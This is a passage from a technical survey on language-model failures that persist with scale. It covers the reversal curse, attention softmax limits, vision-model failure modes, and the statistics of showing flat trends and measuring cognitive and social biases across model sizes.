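True probabilities satisfy $p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(B)\,p(A \mid B)$, but a model's estimates don't have to. If A always comes before B in the training text, next-token prediction trains the model's estimates of $p(A)$ and $p(B \mid A)$. Answering a reversed question requires $p(A \mid B)$, which this training doesn't directly teach.

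*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens in a very simple model. In the simplest case, the model has one weight for B following A and another for A following B. Training on "A, B" raises the first weight but leaves the second unchanged, even though raising the second would let the model answer the reversed question. This remains true when the model sees many other pairs in both orders and, under the paper's assumptions, when the model is very wide.

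If the training objective causes the failure, changing it should help. Kitouni and colleagues hid a random share of the tokens in each passage, from almost none to almost all, and trained models to predict the hidden tokens from the rest. A model therefore sometimes had to predict A after seeing B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Next token, same order | Next token, reversed | Random masking, same order | Random masking, reversed |
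|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Invented biographies | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Wikipedia text | 14 | 4.3 | 11 | 7.9 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the objective matters. The masked models also had a different architecture, but Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results when they used that architecture for every objective. But on Wikipedia text, the improvement was small and the models got worse at questions in the original order. Predicting any part of a text from any other part is much harder than predicting the next token, and accuracy on reversed questions about the biographies kept rising long after accuracy in the other direction had reached 100%.

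Kitouni and colleagues also say that scale can't solve the problem, but their evidence is weak. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the Wikipedia text, and it scored 21% in the original order and 5.2% in reverse. The 4.3% in the table comes from a model with 100 million parameters, but the two models also differ in pretraining.

A better training objective may not give models a general ability to reverse facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared masking objectives on four reversal benchmarks and found that they worked only when training made the model predict the entity that a reversed question asks for. Measurements of the models' internal representations suggested that the models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries, which would mean that the objective taught each fact twice.

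This may also explain why Ma and colleagues' remedy works, since "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" requires the model to predict "Alice". But "The name of Alice is Alice" also requires this and did not work, so predicting the right name isn't sufficient.

### Names and the things they refer to

Both explanations so far concern the order of words. Models might also fail because they haven't learned that relations like "father" and "son" are inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) points out that most existing tests don't fully rule this out. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, show that transformers can learn such inverses under the right conditions, and they attribute the failure in ordinary text to the architecture.

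Wang and Sun trained standard transformers on invented facts about two groups of entities. The training data included both directions of every fact about one group but only one direction of each fact about the other, and they tested the models on the missing directions. When every entity had its own symbol, models with 1 to 18 layers did well, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking) between 0.81 and 0.975. Wang and Sun then gave the entities two-token names, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Accuracy on the missing directions was 0.0%, however many layers the models had.

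The success with symbols seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' theory, but the theory depends on simplifying assumptions. For example, their simplest model keeps the representations of words fixed, whereas Wang and Sun's models could adjust the representation of each symbol.

Wang and Sun propose two reasons why names cause trouble. A transformer recognizes Alice in its lower layers when her name is in the input, but represents her in its upper layers when her name is the answer, and it may never connect the two. Training on one entity can also disturb another whose name is similar. If $a$ is the model's representation of one entity, a training step changes it by

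$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 g_a - \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,g_b$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the patterns of activity that produce the representations of the two entities, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients, which set the direction of each entity's correction. The last term is the interference, which is zero only if the two patterns don't overlap or the other entity needs no correction.

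A test of this used a model that predicts an entity's representation instead of its name. The model could reverse facts, but did worse when it had more layers or when more entities shared each name token. Making it wider helped only a little. Replacing part of it with a memory layer, which can give each name a separate slot, helped much more with almost the same number of parameters (61.4 million against 61.1 million). This is good evidence that the arrangement of parameters can matter more than their number.

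This result doesn't show that the architecture alone is at fault, because predicting representations also changes the objective. Adding the memory layer to a standard transformer with the usual objective didn't help. Wang and Sun also say their design relies on a lot of human help. For example, it assumes that every name refers to exactly one entity.

### Why the flat trend fits all three explanations

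Across GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, the order of the training facts, the objective and the basic architecture stayed the same. A fault in any of them could therefore produce the trend that Berglund and colleagues found. Experiments that changed something other than size provide the evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

The failure probably occurs only when several conditions combine, so removing any one of them can help. Ma and colleagues got half the answers right by changing only the training text, and Kitouni and colleagues got most of them right on invented biographies by changing the objective. Wang and Sun's transformers succeeded with the usual objective once each entity had its own symbol. The tokenizer may be one of those conditions, since both Ma and colleagues and Wang and Sun got their best results when each entity was a single token.

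### Reversed questions in recent models

Models released by early 2026 do much better on reversed questions about real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text of the article. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when questions followed the article's order and 74% when they reversed it. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

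These scores can't show whether models now learn to reverse a fact they have seen in only one order, because the web may well contain many of the facts in both orders. Only a controlled experiment like the one with invented celebrities can rule that out.

Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that the models associate the facts in both directions but have trouble recalling them. However, a list of options lets a model work in the original direction. When asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model that sees Oasis among the options can recall where Oasis first played. Reasoning could help in the same way, by producing candidates for the model to check. In either case, a model could answer reversed questions well without having stored the reversed association.

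Larger models still store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither stored nor could answer questions about fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share that it stored but couldn't recall rose to as much as 40% when it answered without reasoning. That share can rise without recall getting worse, because a model that stores more facts has more that it can fail to recall.

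### A fault traced to attention

In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) looked for an architectural limit in the model by examining its components. They trained small transformers to judge whether statements such as "every number in the sequence is positive" were true. The training sequences had up to 40 numbers, mostly between −3 and 3. The models did well on similar numbers, even in longer sequences, but a single very large number could make them ignore the rest. For instance, when a sequence contained 70, a model judged every number to be positive, although some were negative.

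A transformer layer normally has an attention part, which combines information from different positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Models with only attention did about as well as complete ones and failed in the same way, while models with only feed-forward parts couldn't do the task at all. The models could also tell whether each number was positive when asked about it alone. So they had the information they needed but combined it badly.

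Naim and colleagues blame softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. If the highest of $n$ scores is at least $\delta$ above all the others, its weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-\delta}}$$

With 40 items, the top item gets at least 58% of the weight if the gap is 4, and more than 99% if the gap is 10. Even a large number that is irrelevant to the question can produce such a gap.

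Their replacement for softmax, SSA, grows more slowly with the score. Before scaling the results to add up to 1, it turns each score $x$ into

$$(1 + b|x|)^{\operatorname{sgn}(x)\,n}$$

where $b$ and $n$ are now values that the model learns, and $\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ is 1 for positive scores and −1 for negative ones. Suppose one item scores twice as high as another and both scores keep growing in proportion. Softmax ends up giving all the weight to the higher one. With $n = 1$, the new function gives it two-thirds.

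The change made the small models much more reliable on large numbers and long sequences. Naim and colleagues also trained two 114-million-parameter language models on the same 10 billion tokens, one with softmax and one with the replacement. The replacement lowered perplexity on similar text from 21.9 to 19.7 and raised accuracy on ARC-Easy from 29% to 54%. But they trained only one model of each kind, and the softmax model was close to chance on several tests, so the comparison may overstate the benefit.

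The paper describes the failure as architectural and independent of scale, but its tests of larger models only partly support this. When prompted with examples, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters handled unusual numbers better than Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, though neither handled longer sequences well. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model also handled large numbers while still using softmax, so that part of the failure wasn't an absolute limit of the architecture. The difficulty with longer sequences remained, and nobody has tested the replacement for softmax in a model of that size.

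### Visual skills that stay hard

Research on vision-language models provides a broader list of candidates for such limits. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write questions about photographs that a second model would get wrong. They used a third model to check the questions and answers, and rewarded the first for valid, varied questions that produced errors. They then sorted the questions by the skills required to answer them.

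They call a skill "universally hard" if all three models they tested had high failure rates on it. The table shows some of these skills, followed by three on which the models differed widely. The figures are the percentage of valid questions each model got wrong when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote them.

| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
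| Sign recognition | 57.5 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| Logo recognition | 56.6 | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| Label detection | 61.9 | 49.4 | 43.1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 59.6 | 48.6 | 40.7 |
| Fine-grained difference detection | 58.2 | 44.4 | 12.2 |
| Adjacency relations | 51.4 | 46.3 | 16.4 |
| Image completion | 42.9 | 51.7 | 16.7 |

Jain and colleagues suggest that greater capacity alone won't fix the universally hard skills. The results are weak evidence for this, partly because a skill can be hard for every model without being flat. Failures on traffic signs, for example, fell by almost a third from the smallest model to the largest. The range of sizes is also narrow, and the largest model belongs to a newer generation. Most of the improvement in the last three rows came between the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and the small difference in size is unlikely to explain it.

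The failure rates also depend on which model writes the questions. On questions about user interfaces, the 8-billion-parameter model failed 23.5% of the time when the 3-billion-parameter model wrote the questions and 50.0% when a 7-billion-parameter model did. Because the question-writer adapts its questions to the model being tested, the models didn't all answer the same ones, and a better model may have faced harder questions. The list is a good source of skills to investigate, but showing which failures are flat would require a fixed set of questions and more model sizes from one generation.

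### Proofs that some failures must remain

A more ambitious argument tries to establish limits at any scale by proof. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, begin with a method from set theory called diagonalization. Take a list of models $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and a list of questions $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, and define the correct answers $f$ so that

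$$f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i)$$

for every $i$. Each model then gets at least one question wrong, whatever its size or training.

This proves that for any list of models, there is some subject that every model on the list gets partly wrong. But the subject in the proof is artificial. It is constructed from the models' own answers, as if a teacher wrote the answer key after reading the exams to make sure every student got something wrong, so it need not resemble anything people ask about. Its answers are also computable, so some program outside the list gets them all right.

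A second theorem is meant to show that each model can be made to fail on infinitely many questions, but its proof contains a mistake. The proof uses question $k$ to contradict model $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always model $k$, so it again guarantees only one failure per model. A schedule that returns to every model infinitely often would fix the proof.

Another of their results concerns the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so any language model that always answers will be wrong infinitely often. But infinitely many cases can still be a tiny share of the total, as powers of ten are among whole numbers. A model's failure rate on the programs people write could keep falling as the model grows.

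Mohsin and colleagues also prove that a model of fixed size can't store unlimited arbitrary facts, and that learning such facts takes a great many examples. The storage limit rises with the number of parameters, so performance should improve with size. A shortage of examples is a problem with the data.

None of these results explains the reversal curse. A simple database can look up a marriage from either spouse, and even the smallest GPT-3 model could reverse a fact given in the prompt. A proof that every model must fail somewhere is no reason to think this particular failure is unavoidable.

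## The case that a flat trend alone identifies no cause

The flat trend in the reversal curse fits explanations based on the training data, the objective and the architecture about equally well. A sceptic would say that flat trends usually fit several explanations, and that many are less flat than they look.

### What the models in a family share

A comparison within a model family varies size and holds training data, tokenizer, objective and architecture more or less constant. If the failure rate doesn't change, size made little difference over the range tested, given that data and design. Holding the other factors constant makes the comparison a good test of size, but it also means the comparison can't show whether any of them causes the failure. The finding about size may not hold for models larger than those tested, as the late rise in MMLU scores found by Du and colleagues shows.

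Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CritICL*, measured how similar the mistakes are among models in the same family. They had small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models answer about 15,000 maths questions five times each, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the kinds of mistake in every wrong answer. They then ranked the kinds of mistake by frequency and did the same for the largest model in each family. The pooled ranking from the Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking for the 72-billion-parameter model. The correlation for Llama was 0.88, but between the two families it was only 0.43 to 0.46.

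These rankings describe the mix of mistakes, which can stay the same while the number of mistakes falls. On the MATH benchmark, for instance, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 63% of the problems without examples, while the 32-billion-parameter one solved 42%. The rankings therefore don't show that any failure rate is flat.

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that the mistakes carry over because the models share an architecture, tokenizer, pretraining pipeline and instruction tuning. The gap between the correlations within and across families supports the general idea. But the correlation within a family would be just as high whichever of those four factors was responsible.

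Testing several model families only partly narrows down the cause of a flat trend, because models from different families can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. Sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. However, accurate models also tended to share wrong answers when they had different developers and architectures. They may have learned from much the same web text, or the shared answers may reflect tempting options and mistakes in the answer key. If a failure rate stays flat as models get larger in five families, the cause could be anything the five have in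 common, including the test.

### Opposite trends can cancel

Suppose that a model sometimes does a distractor task instead of the real one, and is then always wrong. If this happens on a fraction $d$ of the questions, and the model gets a fraction $s$ of the others right, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-d) \times s$$

Here $s$ is the model's skill and $d$ is how strongly the distractor attracts the model. The table shows five invented models in order of size, with accuracy and errors as percentages of all questions.

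| Model | Skill $s$ | Pull $d$ | Accuracy | Errors from the distractor | Errors from lack of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1/6 | 50 | 17 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1/6 | 67 | 17 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

A test of only the first three models would show a flat trend, even though skill rose by half. That trend has no single cause. The first model fails only because it lacks skill, while two-thirds of the third model's errors come from the distractor, which a different prompt or different training data might remove. Once the distractor's pull weakens, accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, and almost none of that gain comes from new skill.

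Exact cancellation requires a coincidence. To hold accuracy at 50%, the pull has to equal $d = 1 - 0.5/s$ at every size, and it can't grow any further once skill reaches 100% and $d$ reaches one half. Exact cancellation becomes less plausible as more sizes land on the same score. Staying within five points of 50% over three or four sizes requires much less luck.

Something like this may have happened on MMLU. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty and scored 56 models on each group by the probability they gave to the right answer. They then plotted the scores against training compute. On the hardest questions, performance fell and then rose. On the easiest ones, it rose, fell, and then rose again. At lower compute, these trends roughly offset each other, so overall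 performance stagnated. It began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions started to rise for the second time.

One of the hard questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The weaker models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%. They gave 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", which resembles the mistake in NeQA.

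The sorting may have produced part of this pattern. Wu and Lo defined a question as hard if the models below the take-off point did badly on it, and then plotted the scores of those same models. The weakest models probably spread their probabilities almost evenly over the options. If somewhat stronger models were more confident but no more knowledgeable, they would score better on some questions and worse on others, and the sorting would put those questions in separate groups. It's less clear that this explains the later reversals. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would show whether the sorting produced the pattern.

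An unchanged total often hides changes in the individual answers. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed copy of it. In 145 of them, the two had the same accuracy on a test, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Models of different sizes have far more room to differ than a model and its compressed copy.

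### One training run per size

The random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, and models that differ only in seed can end up with different abilities. Most trends across released model families come from a single training run at each size, because large runs are expensive.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used transformers small enough to train hundreds of times. One task was to count from one number to another, and the other was to add two numbers, writing the digits in reverse order. They tested counting on inputs of length 60 after training on lengths up to 30, and addition on inputs of length 40 after training on lengths up to 35. They trained 250 models of each size on counting and 200 on addition.

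At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models handling the longer inputs well and others mostly failing. In the addition task, the share of successful runs grew gradually with size. But a plot with one run per size could show either steady progress or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

A trend can look flat by chance even when larger models are more likely to succeed. Suppose the chance of success is 30%, 50% and 70% at three sizes. With one run at each size, the probability that all three fail is $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or about 10%, and the probability that all three succeed is the same. So about one time in five the plot shows no trend, although the chance of success more than doubles. Using the same seed at every size is standard practice but doesn't help because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the starting weights that a seed produces at one size have no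 meaningful relation to those it produces at another.

Averaging over many runs removes this problem but can hide another. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer models on the counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then rose. The successful runs, those above 50% accuracy, got steadily better with width, and only the chance of success fell and then rose. If failed runs score close to zero, the mean is roughly the chance of success times the average score of a successful run, as in the distractor example. If that chance fell from 90% to 80% while the average score rose from 80% to 90%, the mean would stay at 72%.

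They also tried a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 sets of random weights for each mix.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models scored close to 0%, far below guessing, because they didn't give a valid answer letter. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. At 10%, the models split into two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above, and chance alone decided which of them learned the format. A researcher who had trained only one model on the 10% mix could have concluded either that the data were sufficient or that they weren't.

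At 10%, the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around 25% or better every time. This could be due to its size or to more passes through the data, since the larger model made five and the smaller one only two. Because only the top of the network started from random weights, the experiment doesn't measure how much complete pretraining runs vary.

Other studies have repeated pretraining from the start, with mixed results:

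- van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Training went much the same way in most runs, with a few outliers.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. Their average scores over a set of tests were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test spread over 1.6 points.
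- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when all the runs saw the data in the same order. HellaSwag scores were relatively stable.

Averages over many tests seem fairly steady, but single tests can vary much more. Claims about flat failures usually concern a single narrow behaviour, so the steadiness of averages does little to support them. Fine-tuning adds further variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the differences between fine-tuning runs were about twice as large as the error from sampling only 1,000 questions. The usual error bars reflect only the sampling error.

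### A flat trend with an architectural cause

One result from the counting task is a flat trend. Zhao and colleagues trained single-layer models at several widths. All of them were nearly perfect on inputs of familiar length and failed on longer ones, whatever the width or seed. This held across hundreds of runs, so bad luck can't explain it.

The cause appears to be the number of layers. Only about a quarter of the runs failed among two-layer models of a fixed width. The task, training data and scoring were the same, so they don't explain the difference. A lack of parameters is also unlikely to explain it, because doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples its weights, and widening didn't help. Most likely, the general method of counting takes at least two processing steps in a row, and a wider layer still performs only one.

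A plot of failures against width would look the same if a bad pattern in the training data had caused them. The second experiment identified the architecture as the cause by changing the depth. Released model families seldom allow this check, because their larger models are usually both wider and deeper.

Even here, training on longer sequences might be a second remedy. The one-layer models did well at the lengths they had trained on, so longer sequences might well have fixed the errors at length 60, though perhaps not at 120.

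### "No significant trend" and "no trend"

Many reports of flat trends come down to a statement that the differences between sizes weren't statistically significant. With few questions, that is weak evidence. Suppose two models answer 200 questions each and both fail 30% of them. If we treat the two results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends on either side of zero by

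$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 0.09$$

The true failure rates could easily differ by 9 percentage points in either direction. If the larger model's true rate were 22%, a test of this size would miss the improvement more than half the time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes ways to get more precise results from the same questions. Comparing both models question by question removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. If the models in the example disagreed on only 20% of the questions, this would shrink the interval from 9 points to about 6. Sampling several answers to each question also helps. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

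Related questions have the opposite effect. Tests of a particular failure often consist of many versions of a few templates, and 200 rewordings of ten questions contain much less information than 200 separate questions. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

To show that a trend is flat, researchers have to reverse the usual test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the standard method, known as two one-sided tests:

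1. Before collecting data, choose a margin $m$, the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Test whether the data rule out a difference of $+m$ or more, and whether they rule out a difference of $-m$ or less.
3. Call the two rates equivalent only if the data rule out both. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

An equivalence test and an ordinary significance test together have four possible outcomes. The rates may be found equivalent, different, both, or neither. Both can occur when a test has so many questions that it detects a real difference too small to matter. If neither is found, the result is inconclusive, as in the example with 200 questions for any margin below about 7.5 points.

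The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of confirming that two equal rates are equivalent is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \, p_d}{m^2}$$

where $p_d$ is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. For unrelated results with a 30% failure rate, $p_d$ is 0.42, so a margin of 3 points takes about 4,000 questions per size. If the models answer the same questions and disagree on 20% of them, it takes about 1,900. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers.

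Singh gives lower requirements for compressed models, such as 2,164 MMLU questions for a margin of 2 points, but these are too low to give equal models the stated 80% chance of passing. The formula uses 0.842 where it should use 1.282, which reduces the chance to 60%. An 80% chance requires about 3,000 questions. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

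The margin shouldn't be arbitrary. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) suggest basing it on what a rival explanation predicts. In their example, a drug halves a muscle's force, possibly by causing acid build-up. Earlier work suggests that acid build-up would have to change the pH by about 0.3 units to halve the force, so they set the margin at 0.1. If the measured change is within that margin, acid build-up can't be enough to explain the lost force.

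The same reasoning applies to model size. Similar tasks might suggest that if too few parameters caused the failures, the failure rate would fall by 12 points over the sizes tested. A margin of 4 points would then be a fair test of that explanation, but a margin of 10 points would count a trend as flat even if most of the predicted improvement had occurred.

### How unusual is a flat trend?

Lourie and colleagues found smooth improvement with scale in only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%. The other 28 got worse, changed direction, were too noisy to predict, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Because smooth improvement was the exception, a flat trend alone doesn't show that something unusual is going on.

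The shape of the trend also depended on how researchers ran the test. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one project's results but improved smoothly in another's. The two projects trained models on some of the same text but differed in model design, prompts and the number of answer options. A flat trend may therefore appear only with a particular combination of models and test settings, so researchers should check whether it persists under other settings before looking for its cause in the models.

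A group at Apple disputes the pessimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, in 130 experiments. With 20 training tokens per parameter, accuracy $Q$ on twelve popular benchmarks closely followed

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

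where $C$ is training compute and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. Formulas fitted to the smaller models predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute to within about 2 points on average.

This is good evidence that scaling can be regular when one group controls the whole process. In a model family trained this way, a flat trend on a similar benchmark would be surprising. But the twelve benchmarks are popular ones on which models were already known to improve, and the fits left out any model that scored within 5 points of guessing. The formula also assumes that accuracy reaches 100% with unlimited compute, so it can't describe a failure that never goes away. Krajewski and colleagues show that many useful tasks scale predictably, which is compatible with the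 irregular results on other tasks.

### When a flat trend shifts the odds

Even if a flat trend can't prove a cause, it might still make some causes more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect for two competing explanations, $H_1$ and $H_2$:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{flat})}{P(H_2 \mid \text{flat})} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(\text{flat} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{flat} \mid H_2)}$$

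The result shifts the odds only to the extent that one explanation predicts it better than the other.

The quality of the measurement limits how far the odds can move. The test with 200 questions finds "no significant difference" 95% of the time if the failure rate is constant and about 55% of the time if it falls from 30% to 22%, so that finding multiplies the odds of a constant rate by only 1.7. In the equivalence test with 4,000 questions, the chance of passing is 80% if the rates are equal and at most 5% if they differ by 3 points or more, so a pass multiplies the odds by at least 16.

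A well-measured flat trend over a wide range of sizes is therefore good evidence against a gradual shortage of parameters, under which larger models should improve. It does much less to distinguish the remaining explanations. A stock phrase in the training data, an objective that never rewards the right operation and a missing layer would all produce a flat trend, so the last ratio in the formula is close to 1 for any two of them.

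Some versions of these explanations do predict a slope, so a flat trend can count against them. Difficult question formats usually hurt small models most, so a flat trend is some evidence against a format cause if scores are well above chance, but not if they are at chance. A flat trend is also evidence against a bad pattern in the training data that only large models can detect, but not against a simple one that small models can detect too.

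Comparing model families that differ in a known way can give further evidence about the cause. If a failure is equally common in two families whose tokenizers split the relevant words differently, the tokenizer becomes a less likely cause.

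## Biases that persist as models grow, and where they start

People's writing reflects their biases, so biases are an obvious place to look for failures that come from training data. But a bias's persistence in larger models doesn't show whether it came from data or, if it did, at which stage of training. The habits that Murray and colleagues traced in Tülu 3 came from post-training. Much of the research on bias points instead to pretraining, which is far more expensive to repeat.

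Researchers mostly study two kinds of bias. Social biases are stereotypes and preferences about groups of people. Cognitive biases are errors of judgement that psychologists first described in humans, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". (Statisticians also use "bias" for the consistent part of an error, a different sense that comes up in the next section.)

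### How a bias score works

One answer alone rarely reveals a bias, so researchers compare answers to two prompts that differ in a single respect. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give an example for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number that someone has just mentioned. The model plays a manager who must decide what share of some testing equipment to assign to a new protocol. The control prompt simply asks for the share. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is

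$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

where $a_1$ is the answer to the control prompt and $a_2$ the answer to the treatment prompt. The constant $k$ is 1 or −1, whichever makes a positive score mean the error that people typically make. For this anchoring test it is −1, so a model that answers 50% without the anchor and 70% with it scores $20/70$, or about 0.29. The final score is an average over 1,000 such pairs.

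A model can score zero for anchoring bias because it has the good judgement to disregard the anchor, or because it didn't understand the prompt well enough for the anchor to affect it. If small models score zero for the second reason, bias will seem to grow with model size when the real change is in comprehension.

### Open and hidden stereotypes

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found opposite trends in two tests of the same stereotypes across Llama base models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. In the implicit test, the model might, for example, be given a mixed list of five typically White and five typically Black names and have to fill the gaps in "___ is good as ___ is bad". In the explicit test, the sentence names the groups openly, and the model rates its agreement on a five-point scale. The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype.

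At 405 billion parameters, explicit stereotyping had nearly vanished, with a score of 0.03, while implicit stereotyping had risen to about 0.72.

Some of this divergence could occur without any change in the models' stereotypes. A model that answered at random would agree with the explicit statement two times in five (a score of 0.40). In the implicit test, it would put a White name first and a Black name second with probability $\frac{5}{10} \times \frac{5}{9}$, or about 0.28. A model that understood both tasks and had no stereotypes would never agree with the explicit statement, and if it always used one name from each group in the implicit test, it would match the stereotype half the time. Learning to do the tasks would therefore lower the explicit score from 0.40 to 0 and raise the implicit score from 0.28 to 0.50. Only the part of the implicit score above 0.50 clearly requires a stereotype.

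The amount of training text also varied. The Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, the two smallest models on 9 trillion, and the 405-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion.

The explicit result doesn't hold for the post-trained models either. Averaged over six stereotypes, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant scored almost zero on the explicit test and 0.50 on the implicit one. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant scored 0.21 and 0.68, so the larger and newer model showed more bias on both tests.

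### Eight cognitive biases

For most cognitive biases, larger models do better. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, using 220 scenario templates written with psychologists. Its resistance score is the percentage of answers that don't show the bias, and the table gives this score for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Representativeness bias means judging by resemblance to a stereotype, such as guessing from two people's clothes which of them is a therapist.

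| Parameters | Availability | Anchoring | Framing | Representativeness | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64.5 | 56.3 | 29.6 | 42.8 | 42.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 49.3 | 55.9 | 13.2 | 47.2 | 45.6 |
| 3 billion | 68.2 | 56.2 | 34.8 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
| 7 billion | 79.9 | 58.0 | 35.8 | 47.0 | 61.1 |
| 14 billion | 92.9 | 70.3 | 36.5 | 39.1 | 66.3 |
| 32 billion | 95.2 | 72.3 | 60.2 | 40.1 | 69.4 |
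| 72 billion | 98.0 | 76.1 | 55.8 | 40.5 | 69.4 |

Resistance to availability bias improves greatly with size. Resistance to anchoring is flat up to 3 billion parameters and then rises, so a study that tested only models up to that size would have reported a scale-invariant bias. Resistance to representativeness bias is no better at 72 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion, but it varies by 11 points in between, which is too much to count as flat under a five-point margin. Some of that movement may be chance, because the 5,000 prompts for this bias are built from about 40 templates.

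Knipper and colleagues conclude that the benefit of size diminishes beyond 32 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 averages support this, since they are identical at 32 and 72 billion. Their calculation that 56% of the improvement came between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters is less convincing. That range covers six doublings, and the largest model of known size has 72 billion parameters, so the remaining 44% would have come from little more than one doubling.

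The representativeness bias hardly changed with a 144-fold increase in model size, but it was much weaker in QwQ than in Qwen2.5 at the same size of 32 billion parameters. QwQ, another Alibaba model, is trained to reason at length before answering, and it scored 58.7% where Qwen2.5 scored 40.1%. The improvement could come from what QwQ learned in training or simply from its longer answers.

The scoring may overstate how well the smallest models resist anchoring, because it counts answers unrelated to the question as resistance. This may partly explain why resistance in the Gemma 3 family looks U-shaped, at 65.1% for 1 billion parameters, 55.9% for 4 billion and 61.3% for 12 billion.

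### Biases that grow

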